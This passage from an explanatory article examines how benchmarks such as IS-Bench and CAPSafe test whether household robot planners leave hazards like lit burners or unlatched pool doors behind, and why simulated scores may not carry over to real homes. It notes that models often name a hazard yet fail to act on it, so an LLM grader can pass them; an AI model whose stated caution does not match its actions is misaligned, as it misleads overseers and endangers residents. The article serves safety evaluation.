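Lu and colleagues acknowledge that only the robot's actions change their simulated rooms. The tests therefore also leave out hazards that people create, such as when a resident walks away from a simmering pot or a toddler drags a chair to the worktop. Nobody can take over the stove either, so the "off or attended" requirement means that the stove must be off.

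Coverage of the four standard cases is thin outside the kitchen.

| Left behind | IS-Bench | CAPSafe | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | tested | tested | not tested as a leftover |
| Cleaning product in a child's reach | the planner only has to mention safe storage | not tested | tested, but the robot is following an order |
| Cord on the stairs | not tested, though cleaning tools left in a walkway count | not tested | falls on stairs excluded |
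| Unlatched door to a pool | cupboards and refrigerators only | cupboards, drawers and appliances only | not tested |

IS-Bench assesses wet floors and sharp tools the same way it assesses cleaning products. Before starting a task, the planner describes the risks it can identify, and a language model grades the answer. Models often name a hazard and then fail to act on it, so a good answer is weak evidence that the robot would dry the floor.

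### From test scores to homes

A planner that leaves behind one hazard in ten in a test won't necessarily do so in a home. The testers chose or built scenes with possible hazards, an average of 12 per scene in CAPSafe, while many real chores involve no heat, water or chemicals. A manufacturer can also make hazards less likely without improving the planner, by having the software keep the robot away from the stove.

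Homes are harder than these simulators in other ways too. In the simulators, a command to turn off the stove works whenever its preconditions hold, but a real gripper can slip on the knob. The written descriptions in CAPSafe are complete and correct, while a real robot has to build its own from whatever its cameras see. Zhan and colleagues did test one task on a real robot arm, which had to heat food in a microwave that already had a metal can inside. With feedback from their checker, the model planned to remove the can first. This was a single tabletop demonstration, and the danger came from running the microwave, not from anything the arm left behind.

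Accident records from homes could eventually supply the missing rates, but only if they include what the robot did. A fire from a burner that a robot lit could be recorded as unattended cooking equipment, with no mention of the robot. An investigator would need the robot's log to find out whether it had lit the burner.
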